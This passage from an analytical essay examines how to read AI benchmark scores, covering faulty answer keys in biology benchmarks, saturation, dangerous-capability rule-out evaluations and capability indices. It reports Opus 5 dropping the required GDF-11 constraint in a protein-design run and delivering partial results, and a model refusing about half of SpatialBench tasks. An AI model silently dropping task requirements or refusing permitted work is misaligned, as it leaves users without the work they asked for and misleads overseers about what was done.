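FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set. Scale AI, one of the exam's makers, did its own review of biology, chemistry and health questions and estimated the rate of expert disagreement at about 18%, or 25% if a single dissenting expert could flag a question. If a correct solver fails every disputed question, the highest possible score on this part of the exam is between 71% and 82%.

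Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, then checked the whole exam. They accepted 668 questions as they were, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. Among the biology and medicine questions that failed the first check, more than 92% had sound wording, but 38% had invalid answers. The team ran the same models on the old and new versions of the text-only questions, with five attempts at each:

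| Model | Original exam | Corrected exam | Revised questions, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% → 43.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% → 47.5% |
| Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% → 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% → 52.5% |
| Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% → 50.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% → 48.9% |

Correcting the exam changed the scores much more than the trend. Opus 4.6 beat Opus 4.5 by 9 points on the original exam and by 8 on the corrected one. A chart that used the original score for Opus 4.5 and the corrected score for Opus 4.6 would show a gain of almost 17 points, about twice the real one.

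The simple formula fails here because weak models gained at least as much as strong ones. The revised questions were fairly easy once corrected. Grok 4.1 passed 43% of them, compared with 29% of the whole exam. This would be expected if easy questions had passed the filter because their answer keys were wrong.

### Why a verified subset can be easier

As on SpatialBench, dropping questions may have made BixBench easier. Even if Biomni Lab had got all 17 revised questions wrong in their old wording and right in the new, the revisions would have added only 34 of the 36.5 points it gained. If accuracy on the revised questions rose by 30 to 40 points, as it did in Humanity's Last Exam, the revisions added 10 to 14 points. The rest would come from which questions Phylo kept, partly by luck and partly because the dropped questions were faulty, hard or both.

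Hard tasks are more likely to be faulty, partly because they involve more choices. *GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026) points out that at each step of a long analysis of real data, an agent may make a defensible choice that the designers didn't consider. Suppose the chance of failing for that reason is 10% per step. A flawless analyst would then pass 73% of three-step tasks, 53% of six-step tasks and 25% of thirteen-step tasks, so removing the ambiguous tasks mostly removes long ones.

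Suppose a benchmark has 50 short tasks and 50 long ones, and 5 of the short tasks and 20 of the long ones are faulty. A model that passes 80% of the sound short tasks, 40% of the sound long ones and none of the faulty ones scores 48%. Repairing the faulty tasks would raise its score to 60% if the pass rates held. Removing them would raise it to 64%, because the remaining tasks are easier on average.

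Faults in a benchmark can cluster heavily among its hardest questions, as they did in Anthropic's BioMysteryBench. *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) describes 99 questions. At least one human expert had solved 76 of them, and up to five experts had tried and failed to solve each of the other 23. Anthropic had already removed 4 malformed questions from the unsolved group. By July, after outside feedback, it had removed 6 more from that group and 3 of the 76 solved questions. In total, it removed 10 of the 27 questions that the experts had failed to solve (37%) and 3 of the 76 that at least one had solved (4%).

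Claude Mythos Preview solved 30% of the 23 hard questions in April, and Opus 5 scored 49.4% on the revised set in July. If Mythos Preview had failed the six discarded questions every time, removing them would have raised its score to about 41% and reduced the gap between the two models from 19 percentage points to 9. With about 17 questions left, each one is worth about 6 points.

Checking failed tasks first can also bias a subset, because reviewers look for faults in tasks that models fail and overlook tasks that models pass for the wrong reason. Suppose 10 of 100 tasks reject right answers and another 10 accept wrong ones. A model that fails the first ten, passes the second ten and passes 70% of the 80 sound tasks scores 66%. If reviewers check only the failures, they will remove the first ten, and the score will rise to 73%, above the model's true rate of 70%. Phylo's cleanup began with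 questions that agents had got wrong. Zhai and colleagues had experts check every question, but they also used models' repeated attempts to spot suspicious answer keys, a method that would miss a wrong key if the models made the same mistake. LatchBio avoided this bias on SpatialBench by giving all 159 tasks to human experts.

Automated audits can cover every task cheaply, but they need checking too. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) tested an AI auditor called BenchGuard on the same 50 BixBench questions. The experts' revisions had addressed 24 issues, while the five models used as auditors each flagged between 43 and 114. The extra reports could be faults that the experts missed or false alarms. The auditors most often flagged instructions that omitted a choice the reference answer depended on.

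Rerunning old models on the new set, as Phylo did, shows how far scores shift but not whether the tasks became easier. To find out whether they did, a tester also needs scores on the unchanged tasks and on both versions of the changed ones. Phylo published the old and new wording of each BixBench question, so anyone with the same agents could run this comparison.

### GeneBench, where the new version is harder

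The opposite happened with OpenAI's GeneBench. *GeneBench* (Li and Ho, 2026) introduced 103 problems in April, each with messy data from a simulated study in genetics or a related field. The agent has to estimate a quantity that depends on a chain of usually about six decisions. For GeneBench-Pro, which followed in June, Li and Ho withdrew three problems with fatal faults, significantly redesigned 54 of the remaining 100 and added 29, for a total of 129.

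Simulation is meant to prevent wrong keys, because the designers know exactly how the data came about. It didn't prevent all of them. Eleven outside experts reviewed 84 candidate problems for the new version. One found that the reference solution for a standard genetic method didn't implement that method properly, and another traced an implausible correlation to a faulty formula in the simulator. Li and Ho corrected both. But they also made many problems harder, and the scores of existing models fell by about half:

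| Model | GeneBench | GeneBench-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.5% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.4% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.0% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 28.7% |

In its announcement, OpenAI compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 28.7% on GeneBench-Pro with GPT-5's score of under 5% on the original GeneBench. This comparison understates the progress because GeneBench-Pro is harder. A chart of the best published score on each version would rise only from 25.0% to 28.7% and look almost like a stall, even though GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-5.5 by 16.7 points on GeneBench-Pro. If the logistic curve holds and the difficulty gap between the versions is the same for every model, GPT-5.6 Sol would have scored roughly 45% to 50% on the original.

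OpenAI also predicted in June that GeneBench-Pro might be saturated by the end of 2026 at the current pace. On the same curve, the pace from GPT-5.2 in December 2025 to GPT-5.6 Sol in June would bring the best score to about 75% by then, so saturation would require faster progress.

The 46 problems that carried over without significant redesign could link the two versions. Running every model from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol on them would give a single trend, provided that all the models had the same tools. This condition matters because the newer test environment includes genetics software that the original lacked. The trend would still be biased if OpenAI left those problems largely alone because its models were still failing them. It would then show progress on the hardest part of the original benchmark, where early gains are small.

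## What does it show when a benchmark is nearly solved?

When the best models pass nearly every task in a benchmark, forecasters have one less reason to think that AI lacks an ability, but not proof that AI has it. Researchers then build harder benchmarks, and the same models score poorly on them. The scores alone don't show that the models mastered a field when they did well on the old test, or that progress slowed when they did poorly on the new one.

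### Why a failure can be more informative than a pass

AI developers use some tests as rule-out evaluations, taking failure as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability. This works when the test is much easier than the capability. A model that can't speed up a single program surely can't replace an AI researcher. But a model that passes this test might still be unable to choose a research question or notice that an experiment has gone wrong.

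Bayes' rule gives the size of the difference. If $C$ means that the model has the capability, then after a pass

$$\frac{P(C\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{not }C\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not }C)}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid C)}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{not }C)}$$

Suppose a forecaster gives a new model a 20% chance of having the capability, and a model that has it would pass the benchmark 95% of the time. If a model without it would pass half the time, a failure lowers the estimate to about 2%, but a pass raises it only to 32%. If a model without it would pass 90% of the time, a pass raises the estimate to just 21%.

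However, a refusal can't rule anything out. On SpatialBench Verified, LatchBio found that Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in the Pi harness and 16.8% in Claude Code.

### How Anthropic's research tasks expired

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes a suite of automated AI research tasks that the company had used as rule-out evaluations. One task is to make a program run faster. Anthropic treats a 300-fold speedup as equal to 40 hours of human effort, and Opus 5 achieved 449-fold. The model exceeded the top human thresholds on all but two tasks in the suite, so in July 2026 the company concluded that the suite no longer provided evidence that the model fell short of Anthropic's risk thresholds.

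The two misses don't restore that evidence. Opus 5 passed 80.9% of the complex tests on a compiler-writing task, short of the 90% threshold. On a forecasting task, its error was 5.68, slightly above the limit of 5.3. The older Opus 4.7 had an error of 4.78, so the forecasting miss probably has more to do with that task, or with chance, than with a general lack of research ability.

A benchmark can stop working as a rule-out test long before it is saturated. The speedup task has no maximum score and still separates the models. Opus 4.7 reached a 372-fold speedup, Mythos 5 reached 431-fold and Opus 5 reached 449-fold. But all three are past the 40-hour threshold, so none of those scores can rule anything out.

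Anthropic still concluded that Opus 5 doesn't cross its threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically accelerates AI progress. Anthropic's staff had used Opus 5 extensively, and it didn't seem close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. The company's internal measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI.

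This evidence is closer to the real question than a compiler test is, but outsiders can't check most of it. Anthropic publishes only some of its internal measures, and it has a commercial interest in the conclusion. The evidence also comes later, because a company can measure an acceleration only after it has begun, while a failed test can show in advance that one is unlikely.

### What FutureHouse thought success would mean

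In 2024, FutureHouse's *LAB-Bench* introduced 2,457 multiple-choice questions about practical biology research. Of these, 41 concern molecular cloning, in which biologists join pieces of DNA and copy them inside cells. FutureHouse expected each of the 41 to take a trained molecular biologist at least ten minutes, and wrote that success on them "may in fact be necessary and sufficient" for a valuable AI assistant for biology. If so, a model's performance on these questions would show whether it could be such an assistant.

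*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) reports that models have since exceeded the human score on the cloning questions. That score was easy to beat because the questions were so laborious that FutureHouse's human evaluators often didn't think them worth the time. Models could also get some questions right by eliminating unlikely options and guessing. FutureHouse disclosed both problems when it released the test.

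LABBench2, which has some of the same authors, replaces these questions with 14 tasks that require a complete cloning protocol, including the enzymes, the pieces of DNA and every step. A program checks each protocol by simulating it. Models did very badly when they had to look up the DNA sequences themselves. They may still be valuable to a biologist who can supply the sequences, so FutureHouse's claim may have been right. But a high score on the old questions couldn't show how much of a cloning project a model could take over.

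The second claim, from *Announcing BixBench* (Rodriques, Mitchener and colleagues, 2025), was that saturating BixBench "would signify a major breakthrough in AI development for scientific research". The better of the two models tested scored 17%. With answer options and no way to decline, both did only slightly better than guessing. Thirteen months later, GPT-5.5 got 49 of 50 questions right on the cleaned-up version.

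By most standards that was a breakthrough in AI development, even allowing for the effect of the cleanup. But Rodriques and colleagues had also written that fully autonomous bioinformatics research was out of reach, and a near-perfect score on short questions did not show that models could do it. Their prediction included no consequence outside the benchmark, so nobody can say definitively whether it came true.

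### What makes the successors harder

Most of the newer benchmarks are harder because the agent has to do more of the work. In LABBench2, the agent answers questions about scientific figures given the figure, the whole paper, or only the question, in which case it has to find the paper first. Models read figures well when they had them, but scored lower when they had to search. Laurent and colleagues report that accuracy was 26% to 46% lower than on the matching parts of LAB-Bench. GPT-5.2 with tools leads Edison Scientific's leaderboard with an average of 0.609. That model dates from December 2025, so its score is a poor guide to what the best current models can do.

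Agents choose their own methods in SpatialBench-Long. Diks and colleagues drew its 24 tasks from four studies and excluded many published claims that they couldn't reproduce reliably. At release in May 2026, the best agents passed 11.1% of their attempts (95% interval 5.7% to 20.4%) and solved only four or five of the tasks at least once. GPT-5.6 Sol soon surpassed that rate, passing about 39% of its attempts in LatchBio's later tests.

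On scBench-Long, the single-cell counterpart, the best result at release was 25.4%, from Opus 4.8 in Claude Code. LatchBio found that agents often reached the right intermediate results and then drew the wrong conclusion. In tasks about immune cells that recognise melanoma, for example, they relied on genes that biologists commonly associate with such cells. They should have combined the data on which cells had attached to tumour cells, or to cells that display tumour fragments, with the data on which cells had multiplied.

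*BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) is closer to a complete study. It gave agents the raw data from 20 published studies, 67 gigabytes on average, and asked them to recreate 138 tables and other results. An average attempt took 6.8 hours and cost $43. GPT-5.6 Sol led with a score of 0.48, meaning about half of its results were close enough to the published ones to support the same biological interpretation. Opus 5 scored only 0.41, partly because it saved some results in the wrong format.

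Compounding errors explain only part of the difficulty of BixBench3. Averaged over 13 models, 30% of results directly from raw data passed, compared with 44% of those one step further on and 24% of those three or more steps from the raw data. If compounding were the only problem, the results closest to the raw data should have passed most often. The amount of data also seems to matter, since the average score was only 0.10 on tasks with more than 100 gigabytes.

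Two other successors test longer work in different ways. The team behind Terminal-Bench, a test of agents that work on a command line, released Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 in August 2026, with 70 workflows from across the sciences. Shaked and Nagisetty (2026), in *OmicsBench*, split 97 analyses into 662 steps and gave them to the agent one at a time in a continuous session. (LatchBio has an unrelated benchmark with the same name.)

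| Benchmark | Date | What the score measures | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpatialBench-Long | May 2026 | Attempts with the exact final answer | 11.1% at release, later about 39% |
| scBench-Long | Mid-2026 | Attempts with the exact final answer | 25.4% at release |
| BixBench3 | August 2026 | Share of results close to the published ones | 0.48 at release |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | August 2026 | Attempts that solve the task | 30.0% at release |
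| OmicsBench | October 2026 | Average credit per step | 0.57, or 0.67 with feedback and retries |

These scores can't rank the benchmarks by difficulty, because the grading differs too much. On OmicsBench, the agents' average scores ranged from 0.43 to 0.57 without feedback. But excluding steps with a fixed list of possible answers, only 15% to 24% of steps reached the benchmark's passing mark of 0.7 on the first attempt. The agents seem to do about half the work or fail at most of it, depending on whether partial credit counts.

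### A low score on a new benchmark

GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the cleaned-up BixBench questions in April 2026 and about 0.44 on BixBench3 in August. The model hadn't lost any ability, although a chart that put both scores on one line would show a collapse. Koch and colleagues describe the individual steps in BixBench3 as comparable to the tasks in the original BixBench, so agents now attempt a series of tasks that would each have been a separate test before.

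Scores on a new benchmark also start low by design, so they reflect the designers' choice of difficulty as well as the state of AI. For Terminal-Bench-Science, reviewers looked for tasks that the newest models couldn't solve easily, and calibrated the release against Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Of 920 proposals, 70 became tasks. Opus 5 scored highest, at 30.0%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 22.4%.

Starting scores are therefore a poor way to track progress. The best score on SpatialBench was 38.4% at its release in December 2025. The best agent passed 49.7% of its runs on a proteomics benchmark that LatchBio released in November 2026, after nearly a year of new models. LatchBio's *Researching and Improving AI Agents for Biology* gives a top score of 30.2% on another new benchmark, about vaccines and treatments for respiratory viruses. A plot of only these starting scores would show little progress,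 although scores on each older benchmark had risen a great deal.

Terminal-Bench could produce a stall of this kind indefinitely. Its team plans regular releases that add tasks, retire those that agents have saturated, and match the difficulty to the best current models. If every release started at about 30%, the headline score would stay there however good the models became. The team labels each task with a version, so a forecaster can avoid this problem by tracking new models' scores on the original 70 tasks. Scores on BioBench-Hard, LatchBio's December collection of its 80 hardest tasks, also won't be comparable with those on the benchmarks the tasks came from, because the tasks are newly improved versions.

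### A high score on an old benchmark

Anthropic's biology tests of Opus 5 show that a strong score can fail to carry over to a longer job. In one test, a model gets measurements for a set of RNA sequences, predicts the measurements for others and designs new sequences that should score highly. The model can use tools for up to two hours, and Anthropic compares its results with those of 57 people from the top of the US job market in machine learning for biology. Opus 5's average score beat three quarters of these people on both prediction and design, and it did slightly better than Mythos 5 overall.

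Anthropic also gave both models a 24-hour protein-design campaign with a budget of $10,000. The goal was to design 30 proteins that bind to GDF-8, which regulates muscle, but not to the nearly identical GDF-11. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs, ranked and checked. One run of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs after dropping the requirement to avoid GDF-11. The other run delivered nothing and produced no output for the final eight hours.

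Three runs are too few to estimate how often Opus 5 fails at such work, and Anthropic used an early version of the model. The comparison also counts designs rather than proteins shown to bind. But the cause of the failure is informative, because Opus 5 kept getting stuck in elaborate checks of its own work, which does much less damage in a well-defined task that ends after two hours.

Most benchmarks also tell the agent what to investigate. BixBench3 even supplies the methods, because a valid alternative could produce results that its graders would reject. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), which is unrelated to FutureHouse's LAB-Bench, instead asked agents to choose the next step in a research project. It gave them 20 sets of real laboratory records, each ending just before the researchers made that choice.

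GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the grading criteria and Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next experiment, though one-sentence hints showed they had the relevant knowledge. Reilly and colleagues based the criteria on what the laboratory decided, so an agent could lose marks for choosing a sensible alternative. Even so, the effect of the hints suggests that a benchmark whose questions point to the important evidence can overestimate how well an agent would work alone.

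### Is time to saturation a useful measure?

If percentages on different benchmarks aren't comparable, a forecaster might instead compare time to saturation, the number of months from a benchmark's release until the best models score near the attainable maximum. A month is the same length for every benchmark, and if each new benchmark saturated in half the time of the one before, that would look like clear evidence of acceleration.

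The trouble is that designers influence this number too. If scores follow the logistic curve with steepness $a$, and ability rises by $v$ units a month, the time from a starting score $s_0$ to a later score $s_1$ is

$$T=\frac{1}{av}\left[\ln\frac{s_1}{1-s_1}-\ln\frac{s_0}{1-s_0}\right]$$

At the same pace of AI progress, a benchmark where scores start at 5% takes about 70% longer to reach 90% than one where they start at 30%. Scores rise more gradually on a benchmark whose tasks vary widely in difficulty, so it also takes longer to reach 90%.

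The time to reach a given score also depends on the maximum attainable score. Scores on BixBench reached 98% in 13 months, but only on the cleaned-up questions. Phylo's results imply that between 37% and 46% of the original questions were faulty, so an agent that failed all of those could score at most 54% to 63%. Scores on the original version might never reach 90%.

A high score can leave it unclear whether a benchmark is saturated. On November 5, 2026, a little over six months after BioMysteryBench was released, Vals AI listed Sonnet 5.5 first on the test with 81.1%. That is equivalent to 73 of the 90 questions left after Anthropic's corrections. Coincidentally, 73 is also the number of those questions that at least one human expert had solved. The best models may be close to the maximum if the other 17 can't be solved from the data, but if they can, almost a fifth of the benchmark remains.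 The three leading models were within two points of each other, so the test already barely distinguishes them.

Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench* reports that models already performed on par with human experts when the test came out, so BioMysteryBench's six months can't be compared directly with BixBench's 13.

The average time to saturation comes out too short if it includes only solved benchmarks. Suppose five benchmarks are released on the same day, and a year later models have saturated two of them, after eight and ten months. The average for those two is nine months, but the median for all five is at least a year. Statisticians handle this with survival analysis, which counts the other three as lasting "at least 12 months" instead of leaving them out.

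The time between two fixed scores on unchanged tasks is a better measure. On the full BixBench, the best published score rose from 17% to 52% in 11 months. On SpatialBench-Long, the score rose from 11% to about 39% between GPT-5.5 and the next major OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The two rises are nearly equal on the logistic scale, at about 1.7 and 1.6 units, but the second took much less time. That is some evidence of acceleration, but SpatialBench-Long has only 24 tasks from four studies, and the BixBench scores came from different harnesses. The two benchmarks may also differ in steepness, in which case equal rises on this scale wouldn't be equal gains in ability.

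Time to saturation is more useful for planning. A developer that relies on a rule-out evaluation needs a replacement before models start to pass it, and judging by recent benchmarks, it may have only months to find one. The Terminal-Bench team released a benchmark in August and set an October 5 deadline for tasks in the next version.

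## Can many benchmarks together give a steadier signal?

Many benchmarks together give a steadier measure of general progress than any one of them, because the quirks of single tests partly cancel out. They also give a forecaster a baseline for judging a narrow score. If a model has improved at nearly everything, a higher score on a biology benchmark is expected, and only the part of the jump that general progress can't explain is evidence of a change specific to biology.

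### Filling in an incomplete table

Nobody has run every model on every benchmark. Testers rarely run old models on new tests, or new models on tests that earlier models have already solved. For *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues collected 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which cover less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They assume that every benchmark follows the logistic curve, and use the scores to estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope.

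This can link models that never took the same test. Suppose models A and B score 50% and 73% on an easy benchmark, while B and C score 27% and 73% on a harder one. If both benchmarks have a slope of 1, B is one unit above A, and C is two units above B. C is therefore three units above A, and the harder benchmark is two units more difficult than the easy one.

Estimating the slopes requires more overlap. If the harder benchmark had a slope of 2, its scores would climb twice as fast, and C would be only one unit above B. The two scores are consistent with either slope, but we can tell which is right from other models if their results on other benchmarks show how far apart they are. Ho and colleagues therefore left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

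A standard least-squares program then fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. It starts with the capabilities and difficulties at 0 and the slopes at 1, calculates the score these values imply for each filled cell, and adjusts them to bring the implied scores closer to the real ones. A mild penalty discourages extreme values. The scores alone don't determine the scale's zero or unit, because the implied scores stay the same if you add 5 to every capability and difficulty, or double them all and halve the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore give WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

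The research organisation Epoch AI, where three of the paper's five authors work, publishes an updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index uses different units, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On that scale, the paper's frontier trend is about 13 points a year.

### Forecasts and false alarms

For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the fitted curve explains 71% of the variation in scores on average, and for those with more than 40 it explains 81%. If scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 points, the typical error is still 9 to 11 points, and errors would presumably be larger for scores that weren't used to fit the curve. Some errors follow a pattern. Claude models tend to score higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and lower than predicted on GeoBench, which requires interpreting images.

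As a harder test, Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models that METR had measured to relate capability to time horizon, then predicted the time horizons of the rest. The predictions explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks with enough data.

Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues deliberately chose September 2024 as the least favourable date from which to test a straight-line forecast. That forecast would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year, because reasoning models arrived just after September.

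They also simulated a sudden doubling in the speed of progress to measure how quickly their method would detect it. Detection takes two to three months if noise is moderate and all models speed up. Raising the noise from half the baseline to four times the baseline makes detection take about four times as long. But the method also raised an alarm in 38% of simulations in which nothing had changed, with a range of 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Epoch AI's summary for general readers mentions the quick detection but not the false alarms. The omission matters because, at a 38% false alarm rate, an alarm would raise a forecaster's estimate of the chance that progress has doubled in speed from 20% to only about 40%, even if the method never missed a real doubling. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate.

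On the real scores, the method found a break in the spring of 2024, when the annual gain rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units. This 1.95-fold acceleration fell just short of the twofold threshold for a detection.

### How much separate information a narrow benchmark holds

A general index works only if benchmarks largely agree. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for two in different categories. The index has a median correlation of 0.90 with the benchmarks, though the lowest is 0.46. These last two figures are partly circular, since the index is built from those benchmarks.

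Two rankings with a correlation of 0.68 share roughly 46% of their variation (0.68 squared), so a benchmark in another category seems to hold about as much separate information as shared information. The separate part includes sampling noise and differences between harnesses as well as knowledge about a field.

Epoch AI points out that benchmarks with a long record agree more than they would on recent models alone, because a model from 2019 will lose to one from 2025 on almost any test. If recent models vary half as much in ability as the full set, a standard correction lowers a correlation of 0.73 to about 0.47, and the shared variation from 53% to 22%.

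So a narrow benchmark adds little to the index when a forecaster compares GPT-4 with GPT-5, but it may add a lot when the two models were released two months apart. However, noise is largest relative to the real difference in those closer comparisons. The correlations are only an indirect guide to biology, because Epoch AI's categories are mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other".

### Has general progress sped up?

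Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this on four measures: the index, METR's time horizons on a logarithmic scale, a combination of mathematics benchmarks, and a coding test called WeirdML. For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, checked how well they predicted the later data, then added one more observation and repeated the test. It judged the curves mainly by their error over the following six months.

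Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines fit those three best, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the exact growth rate is uncertain.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and doesn't let them use outside tools. Epoch AI thinks developers haven't trained for this setting. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a break in the trend.

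Epoch AI warns that its three accelerating measures come mostly from programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers, which lets developers train models by trial and error. SpatialBench also has automatic graders, so the same kind of training could raise its scores, but hands-on laboratory work has no such grader.

METR's time horizons have continued to climb. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable because the tasks had become too easy. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that on METR's new, harder tasks, time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and the best public models reach 27 hours.

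That figure is a useful check on the Rosetta Stone trend. GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. By Ho and colleagues' formula, 15 more months at 0.55 units a year would extend it to about 29 hours, or 18 to 50 hours across the interval for the trend. The estimate matches the figure well, but the match is less exact than it looks because the tasks changed.

A single reading of a general measure can still mislead. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Weeks later, METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecasts for software much too conservative. But the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and November's reading of 27 hours is close to her original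 forecast. The new tasks may give lower readings than the old ones would have, so she may still have been right to revise that forecast.

### Anthropic's version of the index

Anthropic introduced its own version of the index in April 2026 with Mythos Preview. This version uses internal benchmark results, so its values aren't comparable with Epoch AI's. In July, Anthropic put Opus 5 at 162.1 (95% interval 158.0 to 167.3) from 40 benchmarks and Mythos 5 at 161.3 (157.3 to 165.4) from 67. It described the two as statistically indistinguishable.

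Anthropic calculates these intervals by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, which probably makes them too narrow. For a simple average, leaving out a random fifth of the data produces only about half the variation that a fresh set of benchmarks would. Even as reported, the interval for Opus 5 is 9.3 points wide. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, puts Anthropic's trend before Opus 4.5 at 15.5 points a year, so the interval equals about seven months of progress at that rate.

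Anthropic judges whether progress is speeding up by drawing a straight line through the frontier models that came before Mythos Preview and checking where later models fall. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were on the line, while Opus 5 was above it, as the Mythos models had been. Anthropic called this evidence inconclusive and didn't interpret it as acceleration beyond that already visible with Mythos Preview. It also found no sudden change in its internal measures of research speed.

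A second calculation compares the slope of the trend before and after a chosen model. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that the slope rose from 15.5 points a year before Opus 4.5 to 28.8 after it, a ratio of 1.86. One very strong model soon after the break could produce this ratio without any lasting change in pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that the scores of the public models alone could reflect a single jump at Mythos Preview, but he argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out because including them raises the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9.

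The July values are also no longer the latest. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2, which came out in November, to be substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers.

### Predicting a narrow score

A forecaster can use an index to predict what a new model should score on a narrow benchmark, then study the remainder, which is the actual score minus the prediction. The logistic curve rearranges into a straight line:

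$$\ln\frac{s}{1-s}=\alpha(C-D)$$

Here $s$ is the score on the narrow benchmark and $C$ is the model's index value. The forecaster estimates the benchmark's slope $\alpha$ and difficulty $D$ from earlier models, using one task set and one harness. The index should leave out the narrow benchmark, because otherwise a jump in $s$ would slightly raise $C$ and therefore the predicted score.

Suppose the line through a dozen earlier models gives a score of 50% at an index value of 150 and 60% at 156. Then $D=150$ and $\alpha=0.405/6\approx0.068$. A new model has an index value of 160, so the predicted score is

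$$s=\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.068\times10}}\approx66\%$$

The prediction is uncertain for two reasons. First, the earlier models didn't fall exactly on the line. Suppose their scores scattered around it with a standard deviation of 5 points. Second, the new model's index value could be off by 4 points in either direction at 95% confidence, which adds a standard error of about 3 points to the predicted score. The combined error has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{5^2+3^2}$, or 5.8 points, which gives a 95% range of roughly 55% to 78%.

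If the best earlier model scored 60% and the new one scores 67%, general progress accounts for 6 of the 7 points. The result confirms that the field is keeping up with general progress, but a forecaster who has already factored in the higher index value shouldn't count the gain again.

A score of 82%, by contrast, would leave a remainder of 16 points, nearly three standard errors. The model would be performing on this benchmark like one with an index value of 172. At 15.5 index points a year, that is about nine months ahead of its real value, so something more specific must have raised the score. The first explanations to rule out are a new harness, a corrected task set and leaked answers. After those, the most likely are training on this kind of data or one newly learned rule that let the model solve many tasks. Scores on related benchmarks can help tell these two apart.

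The method also works for stalls. Opus 4.7 followed Opus 4.6 within about three months and was on the trend in Anthropic's index, so its index value should have been up to 4 points higher. With the slope from the example, its SpatialBench score should have risen by up to 6 or 7 points, but LatchBio measured a fall of 0.4 points. The shortfall is slightly more than one standard error, so the flat score was weak evidence that Claude models had fallen behind in spatial biology.

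On the verified tasks, Opus 5 scored 72.5% and Mythos 5 scored 69.2%. The index puts Opus 5 only 0.8 points ahead, which would predict a lead of about 1 point on these tasks. The remaining gap of about 2 points is far too small to need an explanation.

A forecaster who follows many narrow benchmarks will find some large remainders by chance. With 40 benchmarks and 95% ranges, about two of each model's scores will fall outside their ranges, typically one above and one below. A large remainder is more convincing if it recurs on new tasks from the same field.

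### Do the units matter?

Lewis objects to the index's units as he does to those of single benchmarks. Nothing in the data shows that going from 130 to 140 is the same amount of improvement as going from 150 to 160. He accepts that a different choice of curve would not change the broad picture. The index correlates at about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the models, though he notes that almost any reasonable scale would.

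The choice of curve hardly affects a prediction close to the existing data. In the example above, a straight line through 50% at 150 and 60% at 156 predicts 66.7% at 160, compared with 66.3% from the logistic curve. The gap grows further out, and at 175 the straight line predicts 92% while the logistic curve predicts 84%. A forecaster can therefore use the remainder for the next model or two without knowing the true units of ability, but should refit the line as new models arrive.

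Claims about acceleration are more vulnerable to changes in the kinds of test included. Lewis suspects that new tests suited to reasoning models exaggerated the acceleration of 2024. In support, he finds that benchmarks from that year onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones on average. METR's older task suite may have had a similar break between old and new kinds of test, since it combined very short software actions with longer tasks. Lewis argues that WeirdML showed no acceleration because it is a single test with no such break.

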